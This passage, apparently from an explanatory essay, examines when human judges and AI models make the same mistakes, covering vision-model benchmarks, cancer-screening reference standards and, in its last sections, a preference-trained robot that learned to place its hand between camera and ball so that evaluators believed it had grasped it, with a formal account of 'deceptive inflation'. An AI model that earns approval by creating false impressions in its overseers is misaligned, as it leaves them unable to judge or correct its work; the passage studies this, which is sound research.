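Published baselines can be even further off. V\*, a benchmark about small details in high-resolution photographs, has a published human accuracy of 98.95%. Under guided search, people in *HumanVQA* scored 60.6% on a sample of its questions, not far above guessing, even though having only two options should have made the task easier. For Winoground, which asks which caption fits a picture, the published score is 89.5% and the guided-search score is 87.5%. The comparison is rough because the published scores cover the full benchmarks, but differences in sampling could hardly explain the 38-point gap on V\*. *HumanVQA* notes that the original scores were meant only to show that people could solve the task. It recommends guided search as the standard because this condition is closest to how models take the test, but it doesn't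 treat guided-search scores as the limit of human ability.

### Fooled, or unable to see the detail?

Even under guided search, each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that the human majority missed. Judging whether a model sees something that people don't requires comparing its count with the total number of questions the majority missed, because a model that guesses between two options would also get about half of those right.

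The paper's other figures imply that the human majority missed between 71 and about 105 of the 960 questions. It missed at least 71 because one model correctly answered that many of the questions the majority got wrong. The upper limit comes from the results of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate model, which was right on 93.5% of the questions and so missed about 62. The majority was right on 28 of those, which leaves about 34 that both missed. The majority also missed at most 71 questions that Gemini got right, so it missed at most about 105 in total. Tossing a coin would give the right answer to between 36 and 52 of the questions the majority missed, so the models at the bottom of the range did no better than chance.

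Eighteen questions are harder to dismiss because all eleven of the stronger VLMs answered them correctly, while at most half of the participants did. Luck can't easily explain why all eleven models were right, but it may explain some of the human failures, since a typical question had only six participants per condition. Even if three quarters of all people would answer a question correctly, there is a 17% chance that at most three out of six will.

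Half of the eighteen questions come from V\*. Three benchmarks with many small targets in large pictures (V\*, MME-RealWorld and RealWorldQA) supply 30% of all the questions but 76% of those that people missed and the stronger models got right. Participants saw each picture at 2.5 to 6.7 inches wide and couldn't zoom, so a detail that takes up 1% of the picture's width was 0.6 to 1.7 millimetres across.

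People who are fooled should tend to agree on the wrong answer, whereas people who can't make out the detail have to guess. On the questions that people missed and the stronger models got right, agreement among participants was 70%, compared with 88% on questions that both got right. If agreement here means the share who gave the more common answer, as it does elsewhere in the paper, 70% is about what guessing produces. When people guess between two options and most of them are wrong, the wrong answer gets an average of 69% of the votes with five people, 73% with six and 66% with seven.

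On the same questions, people were 18 points less accurate under guided search than after a glimpse, although over all questions they were 14 points more accurate. The way the questions were selected could produce this drop even if looking longer did not mislead people. The researchers picked these questions because people failed them under guided search, so the selection favoured questions where people had bad luck in that condition, but not after a glimpse. People who guessed in both conditions would show a drop of roughly 16 to 23 points, depending on how many answered each question. Most of these misses therefore seem to come from a lack of detail rather than a shared misperception. The average may still hide a few real illusions, which would be difficult to identify with so few participants per question.

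Letting people zoom would help show whether they lacked detail or were misled by the picture. If they answer correctly once they can enlarge the target, they had lacked detail. The picture is probably misleading if most people still agree on the wrong answer when the target is plainly visible. The picture sizes in the experiment were too similar to test this. Accuracy was only 2.7 points higher with the largest pictures than with the smallest, as one would expect if many targets were too small at every size. Zooming can't recover detail that the file doesn't contain, and it leaves misleading surroundings in place.

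Several of the models cut a large picture into tiles or many small patches and process each one, which preserves detail that a person loses on a small screen. This gave them an advantage here that has little to do with seeing better. When the researchers reduced Qwen2.5-7B's visual tokens (the units in which a VLM receives a picture) from 1,280 to 16, its accuracy fell from 88% to 76%. Someone who supervises a model through a small browser image has the same handicap as the participants, and a zoom button is a simple remedy.

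### The mistakes they have in common

Gemini made about 62 errors, and about 34 of them were on questions that the human majority also missed. Each question had only two options, so Gemini and the majority gave the same wrong answers. A panel of people under guided search would therefore have approved more than half of Gemini's mistakes. If the errors had been independent, the overlap would have been about seven questions at most.

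The overlap looks modest by the researchers' own measure, κ. The highest κ between any model and the human majority was about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one participant and the rest. Both descriptions of the overlap are correct, because κ stays low when a model is much more accurate than people.

Some of the 34 questions may not involve shared illusions. In some, the detail may have been too small for both people and the model to see, leaving them to guess, and two guesses between two options agree half the time. In others, the answer key may be wrong. An expert panel overturned nearly half of one classifier's apparent errors on ImageNet, so questions where the human majority and the best model both disagree with the key are worth rechecking.

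The researchers also asked whether models fail on the same questions as people who only glimpsed the picture or as people who searched it. They compared six dual encoders, which process the picture before receiving the question, with 14 VLMs that read the picture and question together. The errors of five of the six dual encoders overlapped most with those of people who glimpsed the picture, and the errors of eight of the 14 VLMs overlapped most with those of people who did a guided search.

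But every dual encoder was less accurate than every VLM (57–64% against 66–94%), and a less accurate model may resemble people who had only a glimpse simply because it misses more. Three controls addressed this and related problems:

- The researchers shuffled each model's correct answers among questions of similar difficulty for people, which keeps accuracy the same but breaks any finer match. Nine of the 14 VLMs resembled guided search more than their shuffled versions did. Only one dual encoder resembled a glimpse more than its shuffled versions.
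- They formed 16 pairs of one dual encoder and one strong VLM and removed questions that only the VLM got right until the accuracies matched. The VLM still matched guided search best in just six pairs, but no dual encoder ever did.
- They withheld the pictures. Accuracy fell to 49–60%, and the remaining errors resembled no viewing condition in particular, so the overlap doesn't come from the wording of the questions.

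The dual encoders' low accuracy thus roughly predicts that their errors will resemble those of people who get only a glimpse. The resemblance between the strongest VLMs and people who look carefully is slightly greater than accuracy explains. The best match for an individual model often changes with the statistic used.

Models could not usefully predict what people would miss. The researchers told 12 models how a person had viewed each picture (for example, for 80 milliseconds before reading the question) and asked which option that person chose. The accuracy of the predicted answers varied by at most three points between viewing conditions, while people's actual accuracy varied by 14. The predictions were no closer to people's answers than the models' ordinary answers were. At least with prompts of this kind, a developer couldn't replace human tests with a model that simulates the checkers.

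A model's accuracy also doesn't show how closely its errors resemble people's. Athreya and Malladi chose their silhouettes to study Gestalt grouping, which is how people organise separate parts into a whole. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, four matched the average κ between two people, but the median κ of the other 30 was only 78% of that level. The arithmetic that affects Gemini explains some of this shortfall, but not all of it, because several of the 30 were as accurate as the four that reached the human level. SigLIP and CLIP are both dual encoders, but SigLIP was more accurate than people and shared little of their error pattern, while CLIP was about as accurate as people and nearly reached the human level of κ. In 37% of pairs among the 45 models, the more accurate model has the lower κ.

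The result also depends on the task. Athreya and Malladi had the same models pick the odd one out of three colours or three objects and count the groups of coloured points in a chart. The correlations between the models' rankings on different tasks were only 0.15 to 0.62. A model that resembles people on silhouettes may well differ from them on charts, so evidence that human checkers catch its mistakes in one task can't be applied to another.

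Questions can be too hard, as well as too easy, for comparing errors. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an existing dataset of distorted photographs and graded 65 combinations of distortion and strength by how much each lowered human accuracy. In 11 of the combinations, people did no better than chance and hardly agreed on which pictures they got wrong. The pictures of intermediate difficulty were the informative ones. Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong category, which is closer to a shared illusion than κ is. On moderately distorted pictures, several models agreed with people on this measure nearly as much as people agreed with each other, although κ was still higher between two people than between a person and a model.

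### Benchmarks of questions that people find easy

Two other benchmarks from November 2026 instead keep only questions that people answer easily. For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three adults answer each candidate question independently. They could zoom in on the original picture but had only 60 seconds. Su and colleagues kept a question only if all three adults gave the verified answer. They then removed questions that models already solved, leaving 2,876, but did not name the models or the threshold.

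GPT-6 Astra scored highest of eight models, with 65.6%, although a question counted as solved if any of three attempts was right. The best score on counting was 27.5%. In one picture, a comic-style bubble contains the letters "cirto", which four leading models all read as "grito", the Spanish word for a shout. A person can easily catch such errors. But one counting question is an odd choice, because its answer is 106 rings. A reviewer would have to count nearly two rings a second to finish within the time limit, and the rules are supposed to exclude extensive counting.

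Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, started with 315 questions written so that at least one of five models would fail at least once. Four people answered each question using only paper or a plain scratchpad. The researchers dropped the 64 questions that fewer than three of the four got right, then removed another 115 after an audit for ambiguous wording, wrong answers and similar faults. The remaining 136 questions, with three variants of each, make 544 prompts, 316 of which include a picture.

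The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues were more interested in consistency, so they also counted how often a model got all four variants in a question family right on four tries each. GPT-6.2 Astra did so for 92.4% of the families, and the top five averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture.

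GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6% of the questions in *HumanSightBench* with three tries and 96.8% of those in *Humanity's First Exam* with one. Both sets are easy for people, so that alone doesn't determine how hard a benchmark is for models. Difficulty for models depends on the mix of questions and on how researchers use models to select them. Su and colleagues removed questions that models solved, while Kelly and colleagues could include a question after one of several models failed it once, and most of those models were weaker than the ones they later tested.

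Selecting for human ease has a less obvious effect: it removes most shared illusions. Suppose that a picture fools a certain share of people, that everyone else answers correctly, and that the reviewers answer independently. The chance that the question survives follows from the selection rule:

| People whom the picture fools | Survives if all three reviewers must be right | Survives if at least three of four must be right |
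|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 99% |
| 20% | 51% | 82% |
| 60% | 6% | 18% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Benchmarks of this kind almost never include a picture that misleads most people. The typical person answers nearly all of the remaining questions correctly, and on those, agreeing with people is the same as being accurate. The benchmarks avoid the problem of a false consensus only by leaving out the cases where it would arise.

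*Humanity's First Exam* discards questions that people fail. In one discarded question, about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty. Kelly and colleagues also found that in 8% of the models' wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved a familiar puzzle instead of the altered one it was given. The selection rule would remove a question that led people and models into the same false assumption, even though it would provide a shared mistake with a known right answer. That mistake would be one of reading rather than vision.

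These benchmarks are good for finding failures that an ordinary person would notice and for tracking whether developers fix them. They can't establish whether models see better or worse than people overall, because they omit the questions on which people do badly. On questions drawn at random from existing benchmarks, six models in *HumanVQA* scored above people even under guided search. They also can't estimate how many of a model's errors a human checker would approve, because omitting those questions keeps the number close to zero. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't estimate how often models err in everyday use.

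Kelly and colleagues compared what people and models find difficult, and found nearly opposite patterns. On the 315 original questions, people were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and procedures (76%), while models scored 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and procedures. Across 19 subcategories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. This is weak evidence that people and models seldom make the same mistakes, because the researchers had chosen every question for having caused a model to fail, and they scored the 18 models only on questions that had passed the human test. The correlation also compares categories rather than individual questions, so people and models could differ on which categories are hard and still be fooled by the same few pictures within each.

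Screening by people doesn't guarantee that a question is easy, either. In *GestaltBench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected pictures in which viewers must recognise a hidden or altered target, such as a word hidden in a landscape or an animal made of typed symbols. They removed pictures whose target people couldn't recognise. Seven participants who tried a sample of the remaining pictures averaged 66.43%, far above the models' 18.68%, but they still missed about a third. A screener who knows which word to look for probably finds it more easily than someone who doesn't.

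Su et al. and Kelly et al. guard against this by having people answer without seeing the key. But answers used to choose the questions can't also provide a fair human score on them. The four people in *Humanity's First Exam* were right 90.8% of the time on the final 136 questions, but they could not have scored below 75%, because the researchers had dropped every question on which they did worse. A new group would probably score somewhat lower.

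## Medical scans whose truth comes from biopsy or follow-up

Even trained radiologists can overlook something large that they aren't looking for. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five CT scans of the lungs for nodules, small round growths that may be cancer. A CT scan is a stack of X-ray cross-sections that the reader scrolls through. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 (83%) didn't report it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it, and all of them could see it when the researchers pointed it out afterwards.

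Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. The radiologists missed the gorilla because they had been told to look for nodules. Nothing in the image made it look like lung tissue, so it wasn't an illusion, but it would cause the same kind of error in an answer key. Most of these radiologists would have recorded nothing unusual, and if a program could only mark nodules, its output would have matched theirs. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024) reviews five radiology papers of this kind, some of which used findings that matter to patients, such as a large breast mass.

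### Panels, biopsies and later diagnoses

Drew and colleagues knew the right answer because they had put the gorilla in the scans. With real patients, researchers need another way to establish the right answer, and medical researchers call that method the reference standard. A panel of radiologists can agree on what a scan shows, a pathologist can examine tissue from a biopsy, or researchers can follow patients to see who turns out to have the disease.

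| Reference standard | What it establishes | Mistakes it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of radiologists | Whether experts see something suspicious on the scan | One reader's slips that others catch |
| Biopsy | Whether the sampled tissue is cancerous | False alarms, including those that every reader shares |
| Later course | Whether a cancer comes to light within the follow-up period | Cancers that every reader missed |

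The panel's answer is a consensus label. Biopsy and follow-up come close to measured truth because neither depends on how the scan looks. A pathologist still judges the tissue by eye, but under a microscope, without whatever made the scan misleading.

A panel is the right authority on whether a scan looks suspicious, but whether the patient has cancer is a question of physical fact. Medical AI papers often need to know whether the patient has cancer but record the panel's judgment instead, partly because it is much cheaper to get.

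Many test sets confirm some cases by biopsy and others by follow-up. *Artificial intelligence system reduces false-positive findings in the interpretation of breast ultrasound* (2021) compares an AI system with ten radiologists on 1,024 breasts. Biopsy or surgery had confirmed cancer in 73 and found only benign tissue in 535. Radiologists had judged the remaining 416 likely benign without a biopsy, and follow-up one or two years later supported that judgment. Their labels still depend largely on people looking at images.

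In each of the 535 benign biopsies, somebody had been worried enough to take a sample, and there was no cancer. If an AI system flags the same breast, a panel may well mark the flag correct, but the biopsy shows that the people and the system raised the same false alarm. A biopsy can't reveal a cancer that both missed, because nobody takes tissue from a place that looks healthy to everyone.

Biopsy and follow-up can also disagree. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and finding one is called overdiagnosis, as *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) explains. If a model flags such a cancer, the flag counts as correct when a doctor takes a biopsy, but as a mistake when nobody does and the patient stays well.

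### A hundred cancers, scored twice

Suppose follow-up reveals 100 cancers among the patients in a test set, and a panel saw 80 of them on the original scans. A model flags 75 of those 80 and 10 of the other 20.

| | Model flags it | Model misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel saw it | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Panel missed it | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader or a model finds. Measured against the panel's answers, the model's sensitivity is 75/80 = 93.75%, and its 10 other flags count as false alarms. Measured against follow-up, its sensitivity is 85/100 = 85%, and those 10 flags were correct. The panel's sensitivity is 100% by definition against its own answers, but 80% against follow-up. The model therefore found five more cancers than the panel, although it scores lower than the panel when the panel's answers are the key.

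The panel and the model both missed the remaining ten cancers, which only follow-up reveals. These patients are labeled healthy in the panel's answer key, so the model's misses are scored as correct.

Using the overlap between the panel and the model to estimate how many cancers both missed, instead of waiting for follow-up, gives too low a number. When the evidence is faint, both tend to miss the same cancers, and Yi's procedure for transcribing the medical directory fails for the same reason. The panel saw 75 of the 85 cancers that the model flagged, or 88%. If the panel and the model missed cancers independently, the panel's 80 would also be about 88% of all cancers, so the total would be 80 / 0.882 ≈ 91. Together they found 90, so the estimate is that both missed about one cancer, when they actually missed ten.

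Real screening data show a similar drop when the answer key includes cancers that people missed. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (2025) uses records from Norway's breast screening programme. When the researchers counted the 10% of scans with the highest AI scores as positive, the system caught 93% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening but only 38% of those found later. If there were four cancers found at screening for every one found later, as in the example above, the system's overall sensitivity would be 0.8 × 93% + 0.2 × 38% = 82%.

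### Who gets a biopsy

A test set of biopsy results can have the same gaps as one based on a panel's opinion. Suppose doctors in the example biopsy only the patients in whom the panel saw something. The biopsies confirm the 80 cancers that the panel saw, but the other 20 aren't recorded as cancers. The model's measured sensitivity is again 93.75%, which is nearly nine points too high even though every recorded cancer is real.

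*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (2023) acknowledges that women whom the AI flagged but the radiologists didn't recall got no further tests. This is selective verification, also called verification bias. Recalled women were more likely to receive a cancer diagnosis, which favours the human readers in any comparison with the AI. Including cancers that doctors found at the next screening round or later corrects part of this bias.

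The problem is worse when a test set contains only biopsied patients. *Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation* (2026) describes a test on 100 mammograms from a screened population of 1,225 women in Saudi Arabia. All 100 women had a biopsy, which found cancer in 61 and no cancer in 39. The researchers chose this design to have definitive answers, and they do for these women, but the test excludes any cancer among the women who had no biopsy. It can therefore measure whether the model recognises cancers that somebody already suspected and how it handles suspicious scans that turn out benign, but not what the model and the doctors both overlook.

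### Cancers that followed a normal scan

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. Researchers can run a model on the earlier scan, which radiologists had passed as normal. If the model also fails to mark the cancer, both missed it.

*AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports a test of this kind by Manisha Bahl and colleagues. The scans were breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. The AI marked the correct site of 73 of 224 interval cancers, so it and the original readers both missed 151, or 67%. It marked 84.4% of 334 cancers that screening had found, so the cancers that people missed were evidently much harder for the AI too.

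Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, studied 46 interval cancers in Norway, where two radiologists read every scan independently. The commercial system Transpara marked the right place for 16 of these cancers, and the other 30 (65%) were missed by both the radiologists and Transpara. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) reports a higher share, 15 of 18, in a small group of women with earlier breast surgery or metal biopsy markers.

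These studies count a detection only when the AI marks the site of the cancer. Bahl's team describes a 58-year-old woman whose cancer appeared eight months after a normal scan. The AI had given that scan a high score, but it had marked the other breast, over harmless changes from past surgery. Scoring the whole scan as "flagged" or "not flagged" would have counted this as a detection.

UCLA Health's *AI could help improve early detection of interval breast cancers* (2025) shows how large the difference can be. In that study Transpara flagged 76% of the scans that preceded an interval cancer, which sounds far better than a third. It flagged 69% of the scans on which the cancer was invisible, but marked the actual cancer only 22% of the time. It also flagged about half of the "true interval" cases, where the tumour had not yet developed when the woman had her scan. Those flags match the later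 diagnosis, but at the time they were false alarms. (There were few such cases, about 6% of 148.)

### Was there anything to see?

A cancer found 20 months after a scan may have been too small to show on it, or may not have existed yet. Follow-up establishes that the patient later had cancer, but not that any person or program could have detected it from the earlier image. When a radiologist and a model both miss the cancer, they share a perceptual error only if the scan contained some sign of it.

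Moshina and colleagues tried to separate these cases. Three radiologists re-examined the 46 screening scans, knowing where biopsy had found the cancer, and sorted them by what was visible there. Their counts also show how many cancers in each group both the original readers and the AI missed.

| Radiologists' judgement in hindsight | Cancers | AI marked the site | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
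| Obvious finding | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Subtle finding that might not warrant recall | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Non-specific finding, no reason for recall | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| No finding that warranted recall | 19 | 1 | 18 |
| All | 46 | 16 | 30 |

Twenty-two of the 30 joint misses were on scans where the experts could find no reason for recall even when they knew the answer. Of the 19 cancers in the last group, 17 were found more than a year after the scan, which is consistent with many having grown in the meantime. Three joint misses are clear failures, and five more are arguable. So between 7% and 17% of the interval cancers were reasonably visible and missed by both, well below 65%. All of these percentages are rough because there were only 46 cancers.

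Hindsight also affects the sorting, because someone who knows where the tumour is will find a shadow there more easily. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, avoided this by having three radiologists read 119 such scans blind, with 90 normal ones mixed in. They saw nothing that called for further tests in 82 of the 119 (69%).

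Subelack and colleagues suggest that their AI system also picked up risk in some of these 82 scans, where radiologists could see nothing, because it gave 11 of them (13.4%) a score of 50 or more out of 100. This is weak evidence, because 13.4% of women without breast cancer in the vendor's reference group also score 50 or more. At the same threshold, the system flagged 51.4% of the 37 scans where the radiologists did see something. In total, 71 of the 119 cancers (60%) were missed by both the blind re-reading and the AI.

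Other evidence hints that a model can detect signs of cancer that radiologists miss. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* (2026) examines scans taken two and four years before screening found a cancer. On the four-year scans, one model marked the right place in 26 cases, and in 23 of those the radiologists, looking back, saw nothing or only a non-specific sign. The model may have found early traces of cancer, but a model that marks enough scans will sometimes mark the right place by chance. The correct marks therefore need to be compared with how often the model marks the same regions in women who stay healthy.

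### A pancreas that looks normal

*Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection* (Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes REDMOD, a system for detecting pancreatic cancer on CT scans taken before diagnosis. The program outlines the pancreas, measures 40 image features, mostly fine texture patterns, and passes them to a group of classifiers that produce a score. According to BMJ Group, which publishes the journal, radiologists had found no evidence of disease when they first read these scans. The comparison scans came from people who had not developed the cancer up to three years later.

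The test set contained 63 scans from people who were later diagnosed and 430 from the comparison group. REDMOD flagged 46 of the 63 (73.0%), half of them at least 475 days before diagnosis. The original readers had flagged none of the 63, so both they and REDMOD missed the remaining 17 (27%).

Two radiologists also read the scans. They had three years of experience after residency, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Their overall sensitivity was 38.9%. On scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, it was 23%, compared with 68% for REDMOD. Mukherjee and colleagues do not report how many cancers REDMOD and the two radiologists all missed. The number can't exceed the 17 that REDMOD missed, and it could be much lower.

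REDMOD's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.82, which means it had an 82% chance of scoring a randomly chosen scan with the disease above a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An AUC well above 0.5 is evidence that the early scans contained information that radiologists mostly didn't use. Neither a panel's reading nor the later diagnoses alone could have shown that.

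But some of this information could be about age rather than cancer, since models can estimate age from scans. The researchers matched the groups by age, sex and scan date, but across the whole study the future patients averaged 69 years old and the comparison group averaged 64.

False alarms are the other difficulty. REDMOD correctly cleared 81.3% of 539 scans from other hospitals, so it flagged nearly one healthy person in five. If 1% of the people scanned had an undiagnosed cancer, about 25 of every 26 flags would be wrong. A radiologist who sees a normal pancreas on a flagged scan can't tell whether the flag is correct and has no obvious place to biopsy. Often the only check would be to scan the patient again or wait.

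### Years of waiting

Confirming scan results through follow-up takes a long time and many patients. In 2026, Imperial College London reported on an AI system tested on breast scans from 115,973 British women who had attended screening in 2015 and 2016. The researchers used 39 months of follow-up, and the system detected 25% of the interval cancers. Developers may replace a model several times before such a long follow-up ends, although they can run a new model on old scans, as all these studies did.

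Researchers need a trial that again counts later cancers to learn what happens when doctors act on a model's advice, because old scans can't show this. A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) reports interval cancers in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. If the groups were equal in size, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93. The rate ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data fit anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

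One advantage of the trial over re-reading old scans is that nobody has to decide in hindsight which cancers a reader could have seen, because random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers that were invisible at screening.

### Reading race from an X-ray

In the cases so far, people and models mostly struggle with the same scans. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes an exception in which models identified patients' self-reported race from scans almost perfectly, a task radiologists had generally thought impossible. The race labels came from patient records, not from the images.

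The researchers trained ordinary image networks on chest X-rays and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. The AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, depending on hospital and racial group. It was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms.

They then looked for what the networks were using to predict race. Body-mass index alone predicted it barely better than chance (AUC 0.55), and breast density with age reached 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached about 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, where bone shows, made almost no difference, and a single ninth of the image usually worked nearly as well as the whole. The networks could still predict race from X-rays filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. Training on data with the same mix of diseases in each racial group lowered the AUC to 0.75, but no single feature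 or combination that they tried explained the result.

Models do not predict race well from every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that on ultrasound videos of the heart, models predicted age and sex well but race poorly, and the race predictions generalized poorly to another hospital. The models seemed to infer race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. Gichoya and colleagues tested their X-ray models across hospitals and within a single hospital and machine, so a local quirk is less likely to explain their results, but the models may still have combined many small cues.

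A diagnostic model that can recognise a patient's race could use it without anyone noticing. Earlier research had found chest X-ray models that wrongly labelled Black patients and women as healthy more often than white patients and men. Gichoya and colleagues didn't find new disparities of this kind, and a model's ability to recognise race doesn't prove that it relies on race. But suppose that doctors have missed a disease more often in one group, and that their reports supply the training labels. A model that can identify the group could learn to miss the disease in that group too, and a radiologist checking its work would see a normal-looking scan that the model had labelled normal. Comparing the model's error rates between groups could expose the pattern if the dataset records patients' race and its diagnoses don't come from the same doctors' readings.

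## The robot hand that only seemed to grasp the ball

Unlike a model that reads X-rays, a robot that learns from people's opinions of its behaviour produces the scenes they judge, so training can lead it to produce scenes that they misjudge. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by asking people which of two attempts looked better. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes one robot that was meant to grasp objects but learnt to hold its hand between the camera and the objects, which looked like a grasp on video. The developers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the evaluators to judge depth.

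OpenAI illustrates the case with a short animation but gives no figures for how many evaluators the pose fooled or for how long, so the evidence is anecdotal. But the training method is public, and its steps show how the behaviour in one misjudged clip can become routine for a robot.

### From a misjudged clip to a habit

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes the method. A neural network called the policy chooses the robot's movements, and training repeats four steps:

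1. The policy controls the robot in a simulator, and software cuts pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from the recordings.
2. A person watches a pair and picks the better clip, calls them equally good or says that they can't be compared.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the clips that people picked.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its behaviour gets higher scores from the reward model.

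People give feedback on less than 1% of the robot's interactions with the simulator, and the reward model scores the rest. Contractors took three to five seconds for an average comparison. OpenAI needed about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot a backflip. These took one person less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience.

The reward model treats each choice as evidence about a hidden score. If r(A) is the total score of clip A, the probability that a person picks A over B is

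P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

A perceptual error enters at the second step. Suppose evaluators compare a clip of the hand in front of the ball with a clip of an obvious miss, and they pick the first nine times out of ten because they think the robot has the ball. The reward model fits these choices best by scoring the first clip ln 9 ≈ 2.2 points higher. It has then correctly learnt what the evaluators approve of, and the error comes entirely from their misperception of the clip.

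The method allows for human error only by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Random answers favour each clip equally often, so they can't train the robot into a particular bad habit, whereas a pose that looks like a grasp always pushes the scores in the same direction. The allowance makes this slightly worse. If nine choices out of ten favour the false grasp, the implied difference in score is 2.8 points with the allowance, rather than 2.2 without it, because the reward model treats as random some of the choices made by people who noticed the gap between the hand and the ball.

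Collecting new comparisons throughout training helps when strange behaviour scores well because of a flaw in the reward model, since a person will soon see a clip of it and reject it. When people misjudge the behaviour themselves, new comparisons only repeat the error. The method may also stop collecting comparisons of that behaviour, because it trains several reward models and selects the pairs of clips on which their predictions differ most. Once evaluators have consistently approved of the pose, those predictions will probably be similar.

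### Why training multiplies the error

In the hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 images, a shared illusion on 100 of them distorts 100 answers, no matter how many models are tested. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring model tends to favour models that share the illusion, but this can't add misleading images to the set. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the policy determines what the next clips show, and each adjustment makes approved behaviour more common.

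A formula that Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use to predict the results of robot training shows how fast this can happen. It applies when training rewards high scores but penalises the policy for moving far from its starting point:

p_new(τ) ∝ p_old(τ) × e^(r(τ)/β)

Here τ is one attempt by the robot, r(τ) is its score, and p_old and p_new are its probabilities before and after training. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and thus stronger optimisation. Suppose that an untrained robot grasps the ball in 1% of attempts and happens to put its hand in front of it in 5%, that evaluators can't tell these apart, and that β is 0.25:

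| Behaviour | Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real grasp | 1 | 1% | 13% |
| Hand in front of the ball | 1 | 5% | 65% |
| Obvious miss | 0 | 94% | 22% |

To the evaluators, the robot's success rate has risen from 6% to 78%. Real grasps have become more common too, so even a developer who measured them would see progress. The pose that only looks like a grasp can become the robot's main behavior without scoring higher than a real grasp, as long as it scores higher than the misses it replaces and is easier for an untrained robot to find by chance.

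This calculation doesn't require the robot to be wrong about where the ball is, or to know anything about the evaluators. A shared illusion on a test set requires both the model and the human judge to be mistaken, but here only the human has to be.

### What the evaluator thinks happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) develops a general theory of what this kind of training produces when evaluators see only part of each episode. An episode s includes everything that happens, such as the distance between the hand and the ball. The observation O(s) is what the evaluator sees. The return G(s) is how good the episode really is by the evaluator's own values.

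An evaluator who sees an observation o forms a belief B(s′ | o), which gives a probability to each episode s′ that might lie behind it. The episode then looks as good as the average of these possibilities, weighted by the belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

The true value J(π) of a policy π is the average of G over the episodes it produces, weighted by how often each occurs. Its apparent value J_obs(π) is the same average of G_obs. Ordinary training from human preferences assumes that the evaluators saw everything, so it uses G_obs in place of G and ends up maximising J_obs.

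Evaluators can err in two directions. They overestimate an episode by E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and underestimate it by E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two kinds of failure relative to a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the evaluator overestimates the policy's episodes more than the reference policy's, and the policy's apparent value is higher.
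- **Overjustification:** the evaluator underestimates the policy's episodes less than the reference policy's, but the policy's true value is lower.

The robot hand is an example of the first. To illustrate the second, Lang and colleagues describe a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser reporting on last week's work. The adviser is better informed, but the two of them have no time left to plan what to do next. Neither definition refers to intentions, so "deceptive" means only that the policy gains by causing false beliefs.

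Their main theorem assumes that a given episode always produces the same observation and that the learning system has unlimited comparisons. It also assumes that evaluators compare clips by the return they expect given their beliefs, and pick the better-looking clip more often as the gap in expected return grows. Let π* be a policy with the highest true value and π*_obs one with the highest apparent value. If neither policy has both the highest true value and the highest apparent value, then π*_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

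The proof is short. For any policy,

J_obs − J = average E⁺ − average E⁻

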